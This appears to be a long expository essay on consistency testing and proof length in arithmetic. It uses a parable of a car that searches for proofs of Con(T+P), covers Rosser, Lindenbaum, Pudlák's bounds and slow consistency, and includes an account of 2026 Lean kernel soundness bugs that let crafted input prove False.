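Gödel's sentence G works as the example when T is sound, but some consistent theories, including U, refute their own version of G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a sentence that works for every consistent T. Let Pr\*(S) be the statement "some number codes a T-proof of S, and no smaller number codes a T-proof of not-S". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to not-Pr\*(R).

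Suppose that T is consistent. If T proves R, let *k* be the code of a proof. No number below *k* codes a proof of not-R, and T can prove this case by case. T therefore proves Pr\*(R), and hence not-R, which contradicts its consistency. If T instead proves not-R, let *k* be the code of that proof. No number up to *k* codes a proof of R, and T can prove this too. T therefore proves that any proof of R has a larger code than this proof of not-R. It follows that T proves not-Pr\*(R), and hence R, which is again a contradiction.

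So R and not-R both pass the oracle's test, for any consistent T that contains Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognise. An agent that adopts both has inconsistent axioms. The oracle's answers are correct, since each sentence is consistent with T on its own. The inconsistency arises because the rule tests each candidate only against the original axioms, and not against those the agent has adopted since.

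### Testing again after each addition

The fix is to test each candidate against everything adopted so far. Logicians have long used this procedure to prove Lindenbaum's lemma, the result that every consistent theory has a complete and consistent extension. *A Natural Homomorphism between the Model Constructions of the Completeness and Compactness Theorems* (2025) gives the construction for theories whose sentences form a single infinite list. For the agent, the procedure runs as follows.

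1. Put all the sentences of the language in a list, S₀, S₁, S₂, and so on, and let T₀ be T.
2. At stage *n*, ask the oracle whether Sₙ is consistent with Tₙ.
3. If it is, add Sₙ to Tₙ. If it isn't, add not-Sₙ. The result is Tₙ₊₁.
4. Let T\* be the collection of everything that any stage includes.

Every stage is consistent if T is. When the oracle approves Sₙ, Sₙ is consistent with Tₙ, so adding it creates no contradiction. When it doesn't, Tₙ already proves not-Sₙ, so adding not-Sₙ yields no new theorems. T\* is also consistent, because a proof of 0 = 1 would use only finitely many axioms, all of which would belong to some Tₙ. T\* is complete because every sentence comes up at some stage, and either it or its negation is added.

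The agent can no longer adopt both R and not-R, but which one it adopts depends on the order of the list. If nothing earlier in the list has settled the matter, the agent adopts whichever comes first, and the other later fails its test.

T\* can also contain falsehoods. Let T be sound, and let not-Con(T) be the first sentence on the list. It is consistent with T, so the oracle approves it and the agent adopts it. Since T proves Con(T+P) → Con(T), the agent can now prove not-Con(T+P) for every P. The agent keeps adopting sentences because a perfectly reliable oracle reports that they are consistent with its axioms, even though those axioms prove that each one contradicts T.

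Some lists do lead the agent only to truths about the numbers. If T is a sound theory in the language of arithmetic, any list that puts the true member of each pair S and not-S before the false one will do. The agent then adopts each true sentence when it comes up and rejects each false sentence because it contradicts one already adopted. But no program can produce such a list. If one could, anyone could decide any question of arithmetic by running it and seeing whether S or not-S appeared first. Whether the agent ends up with true beliefs depends on the order of the list, which the consistency oracle does not supply.

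One response is to choose the order at random. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a method, much like Lindenbaum's construction, for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The method feeds random strings of 0s and 1s to a universal computer and reads each output as a finite or infinite batch of sentences. If the batch is consistent with T, the method adds all of it to T, and otherwise discards it. This repeats forever, and the probability of a sentence is the probability that it is eventually added. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that the batches may be infinite so that all the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic can enter T together with positive probability.

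If the process starts from a sound T, both Con(T) and not-Con(T) get a positive probability, since either could come up in the first batch. This seems to use consistency more sensibly than the adoption rule does, because a sentence that passes the test remains a possibility without the agent being committed to it. However, this method needs the oracle to check every batch.

### Trial and error without the oracle

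An agent can approach the same result with an ordinary program if it is willing to revise its conclusions. In the 1970s Roberto Magari introduced dialectical systems to model mathematicians who choose axioms by trial and error. *Trial and error mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) studies these systems and two variants.

A dialectical system proposes sentences in a fixed order and adopts each one provisionally, while it keeps deriving consequences. When it derives a contradiction, it finds the shortest initial stretch of its current sentences from which the contradiction follows, and drops the last sentence of that stretch. It also removes every sentence proposed after the dropped one, then resumes proposing from the next sentence in the order. A dropped sentence can therefore return after an earlier sentence that conflicted with it is dropped.

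This program uses only the half of the test that a proof search can carry out. It withdraws a sentence after finding a contradiction, and never waits for a proof that none exists. A sentence stays in permanently if and only if it is consistent with the permanent sentences before it in the order, which is Lindenbaum's criterion. Amidei and colleagues show that when the system follows the rules of classical logic and its starting theory is consistent, its permanent sentences form a completion of that theory.

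The agent changes its verdict on each sentence only finitely many times, and for Magari's original systems a program can calculate in advance an upper bound on the number of changes. But no program can always determine when a verdict has become final. Such a program could decide which sentences belong to a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

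The order in which sentences are proposed matters here as much as it did with the oracle. Amidei and colleagues compare dialectical systems with theories of belief revision, in which an agent that finds a contradiction gives up the belief it values least. A dialectical system has no such ranking, but the order of proposal partly serves as one. If not-Con(T) is proposed first, the system keeps it forever, because no contradiction follows from it and T.

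## What the bounded search returns, and what its result shows

The car in the parable searches strings of at most L characters for a proof of Con(T+P), and either finds one or runs out of strings. It has no oracle and never withdraws a belief.

If T is consistent, the search always runs out of strings, however large L is.

### The cost of finding nothing

The car has to check every string before it can report failure. An alphabet with letters, digits and punctuation has about 100 symbols, which gives about 10^2,000,000 strings of up to one million characters. Searching separately for each of the nine sentences multiplies the work by nine, which adds less work than raising L by one character, since that multiplies the number of strings by about 100. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang would by now have covered all the strings of up to 17 characters.

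A better program would generate only valid proofs and compare the last line of each with all nine targets at once. If T is consistent, this program also finds nothing. A designer who trusts T could delete the search, and the car would take the same actions sooner.

After nine failures the algorithm has not selected a route, so the designer has to decide how the car treats a failed search. If failure counts as rejection, the car needs a default route, which it will take on every trip regardless of the map. If failure counts as permission, the car accepts whichever sentence comes first in the shuffle. An agent with that rule would also accept 0 = 1, because the search finds no proof of Con(T+P) when P is 0 = 1 either.

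The search can also fail simply because the target is too long for the limit. Con(T) contains a numeral for 11131112, the code of 0 = 1. In the official notation of Peano arithmetic, that numeral is a 0 followed by 11,131,112 prime marks, far more than a million characters. Logicians avoid the problem by building numerals from binary digits, using addition and multiplication by 2. The number 11131112 has 24 binary digits, so its binary numeral takes a couple of hundred characters. From here on, T's proofs use binary numerals.

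### From a contradiction to a proof of consistency

Suppose that T is inconsistent, and let *c* be the length of its shortest proof of 0 = 1. By explosion, T proves every sentence, including the target sentence Con(T+P), but the car's search has a limit, so we need to know how long that proof is. Write X for Con(T+P) and A for 0 = 1. In a common proof system, we can prove X as follows.

1. A (the contradiction, *c* characters)
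2. not-A (from the axiom that zero is not a successor)
3. not-A → (not-X → not-A) (an axiom of logic)
4. not-X → not-A (from 2 and 3)
5. (not-X → not-A) → (A → X) (an axiom of logic)
6. A → X (from 4 and 5)
7. X (from 1 and 6)

X appears six times in lines 3 to 7, and everything else after line 1 has a fixed length. So T has a proof of X whose length is at most *c* plus six times the length of X plus a small constant. The search succeeds if L is at least this large. For example, a target of 10,000 characters adds about 60,000 characters to the length of the contradiction.

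These are upper bounds. An inconsistent T might have a shorter proof of Con(T+P) that does not go through a contradiction at all.

### From a proof of consistency to a contradiction

The second incompleteness theorem implies that any theory of the relevant kind with a proof of Con(T+P) also has a proof of 0 = 1. To find out how much longer the proof of 0 = 1 has to be, we can go through the theorem's proof and count characters. D1, the condition that T proves Pr(S) whenever it proves S, needs care because it puts no limit on the length of the proof of Pr(S).

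The limit comes from a fact that Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, assumes about standard formalisations of provability. If a string is a T-proof of S, then a weak system of arithmetic can prove that it is, and the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in the lengths of the string and of S. A polynomial bound, such as *n*² or 5*n*³ + 2, grows far more slowly than 2 to the power *n*. The idea is that a proof checker needs only polynomially many steps to accept the string, and the second proof lists those steps and verifies each one.

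Let π be a T-proof of Con(T+P) with *m* characters. The conversion has five steps.

1. Add to π a proof of Con(T+P) → Con(T), and conclude Con(T). The addition mentions P, and its length is polynomial in the length of P. P itself has fewer than *m* characters, because the last line of π contains a numeral for the code of not-P, which is longer than P.
2. Add the proof of Con(T) → G, where G is Gödel's sentence, and conclude G. This proof is the same for every P and every *m*. Call the whole string so far ρ. Its length is polynomial in *m*.
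3. Since T proves G ↔ not-Pr(G), a fixed number of further characters gives not-Pr(G).
4. The string ρ is a T-proof of G. By Pudlák's fact, T can prove this in a number of characters polynomial in the length of ρ. One more line turns "this number codes a proof of G" into "some number codes a proof of G", which is Pr(G).
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, and explosion gives 0 = 1.

A polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial, so the finished proof of 0 = 1 has at most *p*(*m*) characters for some fixed polynomial *p*. A program can carry out the whole conversion in negligible time compared with the time taken by the search that produced π.

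Step 1 also uses Pudlák's fact. The proof of Con(T+P) → Con(T) includes the line Pr(0 = 1 → not-P), which follows by D1 from a short proof of 0 = 1 → not-P.

Pudlák considers only consistent theories, while this derivation is about an inconsistent one, but the difference does not matter here. Whether a string passes the checker depends on the string and the list of axioms, so "this string passes" can be a true statement about a finite calculation even if the axioms contradict each other. The weak system that verifies the calculation is a fragment of ordinary arithmetic and does not assume that T is consistent. The polynomial bound does require that a program can recognise T's axioms in polynomial time, as it can for Peano arithmetic. If recognising an axiom takes longer, the conversion still works, but the contradiction may be much longer.

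Similar counting appears in work on bounded consistency, the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes a diagonal argument that uses explicit proof lengths and relies on Krajíček's modified derivability conditions.

Let *s* be the length of the shortest proof of Con(T+P) in an inconsistent T. The two derivations give

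*s* ≤ *c* + 6|X| + constant, and *c* ≤ *p*(*s*),

where |X| is the length of the target. If *p*(*m*) were *m*³, for example, a proof of Con(T+P) with a million characters would guarantee a contradiction of at most 10^18 characters. And if the shortest contradiction had more than 10^18 characters, a search up to one million would find nothing, although T is inconsistent.

*s* may well be smaller than *c*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a theory Z consisting of Peano arithmetic and one more axiom, which amounts to the statement that Z with 0 = 0 added is consistent. Z proves this statement in a few lines, so Z is inconsistent. The obvious derivation of a contradiction in Z starts with those few lines and then goes through all five steps of the conversion. A designer who tries to help the car by giving it the axiom "these axioms are consistent, including this one" produces a theory of this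 kind.

### What an observer can conclude

Someone who watches the search from outside, and who has a correct proof checker, can draw the following conclusions.

| Result of the search | Conclusion about T | Conclusion about P |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a proof of Con(T+P) with *m* characters | T is inconsistent, with a contradiction of at most *p*(*m*) characters | P is inconsistent with T, as is every other sentence |
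| It checks every string up to L and finds no such proof | T has no contradiction of up to about L − 6\|X\| characters, but a longer one may exist | None |
| It gives up before checking every string | None, unless the strings it skipped could not have been proofs | None |

The car treats a successful search as grounds to accept P, but a success shows that the car's proof system is inconsistent, because an observer can turn the proof it found into an explicit proof of 0 = 1.

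The second row follows from the explosion argument. If T had a contradiction short enough to leave room for the extra lines, the search would have found a proof of Con(T+P). With L at one million and a target of 10,000 characters, a search that finds no proof rules out contradictions of up to about 940,000 characters. Repeating the search for the other eight sentences adds almost no information, because each failed search rules out contradictions in the same theory T.

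So a completed search that finds nothing establishes a bounded consistency statement, Con(T, *n*), for some *n* a little below L. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) introduces an imaginary sceptic who might not find the unbounded claim meaningful. She would care whether the shortest contradiction is too long for anyone to find in practice. The car's million-character search would give her part of an answer, but it would take more computation than any physical machine could perform.

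An exhaustive search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that T is fully consistent. Suppose an observer initially gives T a 1% chance of being inconsistent, and thinks that if it is, searching all proofs of up to L characters has a 50% chance of exposing the inconsistency. If the search finds nothing, the 1% falls to about 0.5%. The 50% is a guess, and the search doesn't help to improve it.

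No general way of calculating L makes the failure to find a contradiction a proof of consistency. Suppose T is consistent and the agent's axioms are T+P, for various P. If a program could calculate from each P a length within which an inconsistent T+P must have a proof of a contradiction, then searching up to that length would decide whether T+P is consistent. That would decide whether T proves not-P, and T is undecidable, so there is no such program. The same is true of pure logic with no arithmetical axioms. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) gives a short argument that, for any computable function f, there are logical truths whose proofs are all longer than f(n), where n is the length of the truth. The negation of such a truth is a short, inconsistent axiom from which every proof of a contradiction is extremely long.

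Pudlák thinks people attach too much importance to the fact that T does not prove its own consistency. In his view, a consistency proof would be useless if it came from a theory that we did not already believe to be consistent. For the theories the theorem covers, a T-proof of Con(T) would be worse than useless, because it would show that T is inconsistent, and anyone who had trusted T would have to stop trusting it.

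Pudlák considers a different consequence of Gödel's theorem more important, namely that no theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories. This follows from the argument about T+P, because a consistent T can't prove the consistency of any theory that extends it, and T always has consistent extensions.

The agent can't use the table as an observer can, at least while it reasons in T. If T is inconsistent, T proves both "the success shows that T is inconsistent" and its negation. A designer can avoid this problem by programming the car to stop and call for help whenever step 4 succeeds, so that the search works as an alarm for inconsistency. Looking directly for a proof of 0 = 1 would be a more natural alarm, though for a theory like Z the proof of consistency may come first.

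### When the checker is at fault

The table assumes a correct proof checker. If a search produced a proof of Con(T+P) where T is Peano arithmetic, most logicians would suspect the checker before they suspected arithmetic. People have found mistakes in checkers, including several in 2026.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, a system in which people write formal proofs for a computer to check. A relatively small program called the kernel does the final checking. Lean's proposition False corresponds to 0 = 1, since anything follows from it. In a release note dated 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) disclosed that a malicious program could make the kernel accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

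The mistake concerned inductive types, which define a kind of object by building it from simpler pieces, as the natural numbers are built from zero and successor. When one such definition occurs inside another, the kernel replaces the inner one with a simplified auxiliary definition and checks that. This replacement could drop some of the inner definition's parameters. The kernel then did not check them, so an attacker could hide an illegitimate expression there.

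A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture led to the bug's discovery. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the developers' account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

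The original file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Checking a proof with two independent programs is a sensible precaution, but it failed here because the old nanoda had a bug of its own, unrelated to the kernel's. Nanoda did inspect the place that the official kernel skipped, but the file hid an expression that nanoda's bug let through.

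The developers describe the fault as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. That is, T may be consistent even though its proof checker accepts some strings that aren't T-proofs. An observer can still convert the suspicious proof into an explicit derivation of 0 = 1 and check it line by line. If T is consistent, at least one line must break the rules.

Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the exploit as a test for checkers. The file contains a proof of False that uses no extra axioms. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it, and the current version rejects it. The file is 59.2 kilobytes long, or roughly 59,000 characters, which is well within the car's limit of one million.

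The size matters because the car searches exhaustively. According to the postmortem, the bug could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression. People writing honest proofs would so be unlikely to trigger it by accident. An exhaustive search submits every string up to the limit, including those that only an attacker would think to write. A car that sent its candidate strings straight to the old kernel would have reached that proof of False, or a shorter one, long before it finished the search.

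Lean (2026) later reported closing three more routes to a proof of False, in the notes for a release on 14 September 2026. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models. In one, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made its answers depend on the order of the comparisons. Another was a memory error outside the logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory an attacker could push a counter past its maximum and corrupt the object. All three need deliberately constructed input, which an exhaustive search would eventually supply. Formally verifying the checker's code can reduce the risk, but the car would still depend on hardware and on any unverified software.

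### The car with inconsistent axioms

Suppose that the checker works correctly but the car's model is inconsistent, perhaps because two map updates disagree about whether a road is open. If L is large enough, the car can prove Con(T+P) for each of the nine sentences about the routes. It stops at the first success, so the first sentence in the shuffle determines the route.

Each of the nine sentences pairs one of three arrival times for FAST with one of three for SLOW. FAST has the earlier time in three sentences, SLOW does in three, and the other three are ties. So a third of shuffles send the car along FAST, a third send it along SLOW, and a third give no answer, because the algorithm has no rule for ties. If the car breaks ties by tossing a coin, it takes the slow route half the time.

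Those odds don't depend on the roads, so they would be the same if SLOW were the quicker route or if FAST ended in a lake.

When this car's model is inconsistent, the infallible consistency oracle from the first section approves none of the nine sentences, whereas the proof search approves all of them.

The revised step 4, in which the car looks for a proof of P itself, doesn't protect the car from inconsistent axioms either, because an inconsistent T proves all nine sentences and their negations. The revised step's one advantage is that a car with consistent axioms can sometimes pass it.

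One way to limit the damage is to use a paraconsistent logic, which is a logic without explosion. In one of these, the Logic of Paradox, a sentence can be true, false, or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are. If the map marks FAST as both open and closed, the car can treat "FAST is open" as both true and false. It does not follow that there are no roads, because that sentence can remain simply false.

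The drawback is that some ordinary inferences fail. Suppose the car has two premises, that FAST or SLOW is open and that FAST is not open. Normally it would conclude that SLOW is open. But if "FAST is open" is both true and false, both premises are at least true even when SLOW is closed, so the inference isn't valid. Modus ponens fails in the same way for the classical "if A, then B", because it has the same truth conditions as "not-A or B". A designer who wants modus ponens back has to add a different kind of "if" with its own rules, then check which proofs about arithmetic are still valid.

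Con(T) also becomes less informative. In classical logic, a theory that doesn't prove 0 = 1 proves no contradictions. Without explosion, the car's theory might prove both that FAST is open and that it is closed without proving 0 = 1, so even a trustworthy proof of Con(T) would not show that the map is consistent.

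## What a bounded search can certify

A consistent T has no proof of Con(T). But Con(T, *n*) rules out only contradictions of at most *n* characters. This is a claim about finitely many strings, so a consistent T proves it for every particular *n*, if necessary by checking the strings one at a time. The car could therefore look for a proof of Con(T+P, *n*) instead of Con(T+P), with *n* large enough to be reassuring.

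The difficulty is the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are more than 10^40 strings of up to 20 characters, so a string-by-string proof of Con(T, 20) is already too long to write down. Con(T, *n*) is short, because a binary numeral for *n* takes about log *n* characters. Its shortest proof could therefore have any length between log *n* and an exponential in *n*. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least *n*^ε characters, for some ε > 0 that depends on T, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. According to Pudlák, it turned out to be enough for many theories.

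Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, sets out the known bounds and most of their proofs.

| Length of the shortest T-proof of Con(T, *n*) | Conditions |
|---|---|
| At least *n*^ε for some ε > 0 | T is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time |
| At least of order *n*/(log *n*)² | The same, for proofs that may use Rosser's C-rule |
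| At most polynomial in *n* | T is consistent, sequential and has finitely many axioms |
| At most linear in *n* | The same, for proofs that may use the C-rule |
| At most polynomial in *n* | T is Peano arithmetic or the set theory ZF |

A theory is sequential if, roughly, it can code any finite list of the objects it is about. Even very weak theories of arithmetic and sets can do this. Rosser's C-rule is the formal version of "let *c* be such a number". Once we have proved that some number has a property, we may introduce a new name *c* and assert that *c* has it. The rule seems to shorten some proofs, but Pudlák could not prove that it does.

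### Why the proof cannot be very short

The lower bound comes from a version of Gödel's sentence G with a limit on proof length. For each *n*, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Dₙ that T proves equivalent to "Dₙ has no T-proof of *n* or fewer characters".

Suppose Dₙ had a T-proof of *n* or fewer characters. Verifying that proof in T would take a number of characters polynomial in *n*, and would prove in T that Dₙ has a T-proof of *n* or fewer characters. But the proof of Dₙ also gives a proof that no such proof exists. T would therefore prove a contradiction in at most *g*(*n*) characters, for some polynomial *g*. So if T is consistent, Dₙ is true and its shortest proof has more than *n* characters.

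T can prove this too. It has one general proof, covering every *n*, that Dₙ is true if no contradiction has *g*(*n*) or fewer characters. To apply the general proof to a particular *n*, T only has to write out *n* and calculate with it, so the proof of

Con(T, *g*(*n*)) → Dₙ

has a length polynomial in log *n*. A proof of Con(T, *g*(*n*)) with *s* characters then gives a proof of Dₙ that is only slightly longer than *s*. Since every proof of Dₙ has more than *n* characters, *s* can't be much less than *n*. If *g*(*n*) is *n*³, for example, a proof of Con(T, *N*) needs about the cube root of *N* characters.

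The exponent ε depends on how short T's verifications of its own proofs can be. Pudlák used the C-rule to shorten these verifications, which gave a bound of *n*/(log *n*)².

### How limited truth definitions keep the proof short

The obvious way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Every theorem is then true, so 0 = 1, which is false, can't be a theorem. T can't carry out this argument about itself in full, because no formula of T defines truth for all of T's sentences.

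But a proof of *n* characters contains only formulas of limited depth, where depth is the number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another. For any fixed *d*, T can define truth in stages for sentences of depth up to *d*. Sentences of depth 0 are equations, which T can evaluate. At each later stage, "not-A" is true if A was not true at the stage before, "if A, then B" is true if A was not true or B was, and "for every *x*, A(*x*)" is true if A(*x*) was true for every value of *x*.

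Written out naively, the definition at each stage contains several copies of the previous one, so its length grows exponentially with *d*. A trick due to Robert Solovay avoids this by including the previous definition only once, with a variable that ranges over all the smaller formulas whose truth matters. The length then grows only in proportion to *d*.

For a theory with finitely many axioms, the proof of Con(T, *n*) runs as follows.

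1. Define truth for formulas of depth up to *n*. Prove that each axiom is true and that each rule preserves truth.
2. Let E(*x*) be the statement "every line of every T-proof with at most *x* characters and depth at most *n* is true". Prove E(0), and prove that E(*x*) implies E(*x*+1).
3. Apply modus ponens *n* times to get E(1), E(2) and so on up to E(*n*).
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to the definition. No T-proof of at most *n* characters therefore contains it.

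Each part takes polynomially many characters. The third part goes up one number at a time because T may have no induction axiom for E. A theory of arithmetic with finitely many axioms typically has induction only for formulas up to a fixed complexity, and E gets more complex as *n* grows.

Three facts keep the total length linear in *n*. Any contradiction of *n* characters can be rewritten to have depth only about √*n*. The truth definition for depth *d* and the proofs of its basic properties take about *d*² characters, or about *n* when *d* is √*n*. T can prove E(*n*) in about (log *n*)² characters, instead of *n* separate steps, by replacing E with a stronger property that addition and multiplication preserve and then building *n* from its binary digits.

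Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, so showing that they are true requires a different argument. Its induction axioms all follow one pattern, as does each infinite family of axioms in ZF, and Pudlák used this to extend the polynomial bound to both theories.

### The second theorem again

The lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. Suppose a consistent T had a proof of Con(T) with *m* characters. Con(T) is equivalent to "for every *x*, Con(T, *x*)", so T could prove Con(T, *n*) in about *m* + log *n* characters by substituting *n* for *x*. For large *n* that is less than *n*^ε, which contradicts the lower bound. Pudlák admits that this is a roundabout way to prove Gödel's theorem, and suggests that Friedman's bound could be called a finite Gödel theorem.

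The lower bound also gives a stronger result. Suppose T proves that 0 has a property I(*x*), and that whenever a number has this property, so do the next number and all smaller numbers. By the shortcut used for E, T proves I(*n*) in about (log *n*)² characters. If T could also prove that no contradiction has a length with property I, it could prove Con(T, *n*) in about (log *n*)² characters, which is fewer than the lower bound allows. So T can't rule out contradictions even among the lengths that have property I, although every ordinary number has it.

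T+Con(T) can use the substitution, so it proves Con(T, *n*) in about log *n* characters, whereas T needs at least *n*^ε. But T has a similarly short proof of a statement that is almost as good, "T proves Con(T, *n*)". If T has no proof of a contradiction with *n* or fewer characters, then T proves this by checking every string up to that length. If T does have such a proof, then T proves everything, including Con(T, *n*). This argument can be formalized in T for all *n* at once, so the proof for a particular *n* only has to substitute that *n* into the general result.

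So the car can quickly prove that a proof of Con(T, 10^100) exists. To conclude Con(T, 10^100) itself, it needs an instance of the soundness schema, "if T proves Con(T, 10^100), then Con(T, 10^100)". T does prove this instance, since it proves Con(T, 10^100). But a short proof of the instance, combined with the car's quick proof, would give a short proof of Con(T, 10^100), which the lower bound rules out.

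### How far a million characters reach

Suppose that the car looks for a T-proof of Con(T, *n*) with the usual limit of one million characters. How large can *n* be?

If T has finitely many axioms and proofs may use the C-rule, the upper and lower bounds on the length of the shortest proof are close. For some constants *C* and *c*, that proof has at most *C* × *n* characters and at least *c* × *n*/(log *n*)². A search limited to proofs of 1,000,000 characters can therefore find one for every *n* up to 1,000,000/*C*. If *c* is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, it cannot find one for any *n* above about 900 million.

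The bounds don't specify *C* or *c*. If *C* is 1,000, the guarantee covers contradictions of up to 1,000 characters, which is less than a page of text. The guarantee for Peano arithmetic may be weaker still, because the upper bound there is only polynomial. If it were *n*³, the guarantee would stop at *n* = 100. In *Goedel's Second*, a later post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman described the status of hard numbers for the systems mathematicians actually use as "rather unclear".

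For very large *n* the constants hardly matter. On the same mailing list, Timothy Chow asked about the statement that Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2^1000 characters. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, pointed him to Pudlák's lower bound. By that bound with *c* = 1, any proof of the statement in Peano arithmetic would have at least 10^295 characters.

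Where a short proof of Con(T, *n*) exists, the car should construct it from Pudlák's argument instead of trying strings. A program that follows the argument can write out the proof in time polynomial in *n*, while a blind search for it would be as impractical as the search in the original step 4.

A cleverer general-purpose search probably wouldn't help much. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, discusses proof search in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without quantifiers. A proof system is automatable if a program can always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed that resolution, a simple system, is not automatable unless P = NP. Pudlák expects the same of all but some weak systems. For some systems, including those close to ordinary textbook logic,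 non-automatability follows from assumptions that cryptographers already make.

A proof of Con(T, *n*) is not independent evidence about T, however the agent obtains it, because an inconsistent T would prove it too. The proof is useful to an agent that already relies on T and needs a premise about short proofs for a further argument.

### Testing a new proposition

The car tests whether T+P is consistent, and the bounded version of this test is feasible if T already proves P. Inserting the proof of P turns a contradiction in T+P into a contradiction in T, so T can derive Con(T+P, *n*) from Con(T, *m*) for an *m* only a little larger than *n*. The proposition 0 = 0 passes this test easily, though it could never pass the original step 4.

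Some false propositions also pass a bounded consistency check. Let P be "T has a contradiction of at most 10^100 characters", and suppose that T is consistent. T refutes P, but any refutation is a proof of Con(T, 10^100), which needs at least 10^(100ε) characters, or about 10^33 if ε is 1/3. T+P therefore has no contradictions up to roughly that length, and T can prove this. A car that required only consistency up to a million characters could adopt P.

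If T neither proves nor refutes P, the length of T's shortest proofs of Con(T+P, *n*) depends on P. For any consistent sequential T with finitely many axioms, Pavel Hrubeš constructed a true sentence P that T does not prove, although T has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T+P, *n*). Hrubeš did not publish the theorem, but Pudlák proves it in his survey.

P is a variant of Rosser's sentence and is equivalent to "for every T-proof of P of length *k*, there is a T-proof of not-P of length at most 2^*k*". To prove Con(T+P, *n*), T has to show that not-P has no proof of *n* or fewer characters, which it can do.

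1. T checks that P has no proof shorter than about log *n*. Only about *n* strings are that short (counting in binary), so this takes polynomially many characters.
2. Suppose that not-P has a proof of at most *n* characters. Any proof of P has a length *k* for which 2^*k* is at least *n*, so the proof of not-P is within the limit that P allows. P is therefore true.
3. T can turn this reasoning into a proof of P of polynomial length. Together with the supposed proof of not-P, it gives a contradiction in T of at most *m* characters, where *m* is polynomial in *n*.
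4. T has a polynomial-length proof of Con(T, *m*), so the supposition is false.

The exponential allowance in P keeps the check in step 1 small. If P allowed only disproofs shorter than the proof of P, as Rosser's original sentence does, T would have to check every string of up to about *n* characters.

### The conjecture about Con(T)

An agent might especially want to adopt Con(T) as an axiom, since it could then reason from the consistency of its old axioms. In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T+Con(T), *n*). He conjectures that it doesn't. More generally, he conjectures that if a theory V proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(V, *n*).

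One reason to believe this is that short proofs would carry over to stronger theories. If R has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S, and S has them for V, then R has them for V. So if every T had such proofs for T+Con(T), every T would also have them for the theory that adds the consistency of T+Con(T), and for any theory reached by repeating this step finitely many times.

A weaker conjecture is only that for every S there is some consistent V whose bounded consistency S can't prove with polynomial-length proofs. Proving even this would settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The question "Does V have a contradiction of at most *n* characters?" is in NP, if we measure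 time as a function of *n*, because the contradiction is its own certificate. A polynomial-length proof of Con(V, *n*) in a sound theory would be a certificate for "no".

If NP = coNP, such certificates exist for every consistent V. Pudlák shows how to build a single theory S from them. The axioms of S are the true sentences that have certificates, including every true Con(V, *n*), each joined by "or" to a string of false equations such as 0 = 1 and 1 = 0. The pattern of these equations encodes the certificate, so a program can recognise the axioms quickly, and S proves the bounded consistency of every consistent V with polynomial-length proofs. The weaker conjecture is that no such S exists, so it implies that NP and coNP differ. It also implies that P and NP differ, because if P = NP, a program could find "yes" and "no" answers equally quickly and NP would equal coNP.

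Pudlák thinks his conjectures would be extremely difficult to prove. If P = NP, however, a program could determine whether T has a proof of a contradiction that is at most *n* characters long in time polynomial in *n*, without checking every string.

The weaker conjecture would also explain why the upper bounds restrict the axioms of T. Following a suggestion by the logician Fedor Pakhomov, Pudlák shows that if the conjecture is true, every S has a consistent extension that lacks polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency. For a V that is too hard for S, the extension adds to S every true sentence of the form "this string is not a V-proof of a contradiction" as a separate axiom.

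### Slow consistency

Hrubeš constructed his sentence only to prove his theorem. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example for Peano arithmetic (PA).

PA is the union of weaker theories PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on, which allow induction for formulas with more and more alternations between "for every" and "there is". Con(PA) is equivalent to the statement that all these theories are consistent. Slow consistency, written Con\*(PA), is the statement that PAₓ is consistent for every *x* for which the computation of F(*x*) halts.

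F is an extremely fast-growing function built in stages. The first stage is F₀(*n*) = *n* + 1, and each new function applies the previous one *n* + 1 times to *n*. So F₁(*n*) is 2*n* + 1, F₂ grows exponentially, and F₃ outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. After the finite stages come stages numbered by infinite ordinals. F is the function at stage ε₀, the first stage at which PA can't prove that the computation halts for every input.

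The computation always halts, so Con\*(PA) and Con(PA) are both true. But PA can't prove that it always halts, and Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann showed that PA+Con\*(PA) does not prove Con(PA). PA does not prove Con\*(PA) either.

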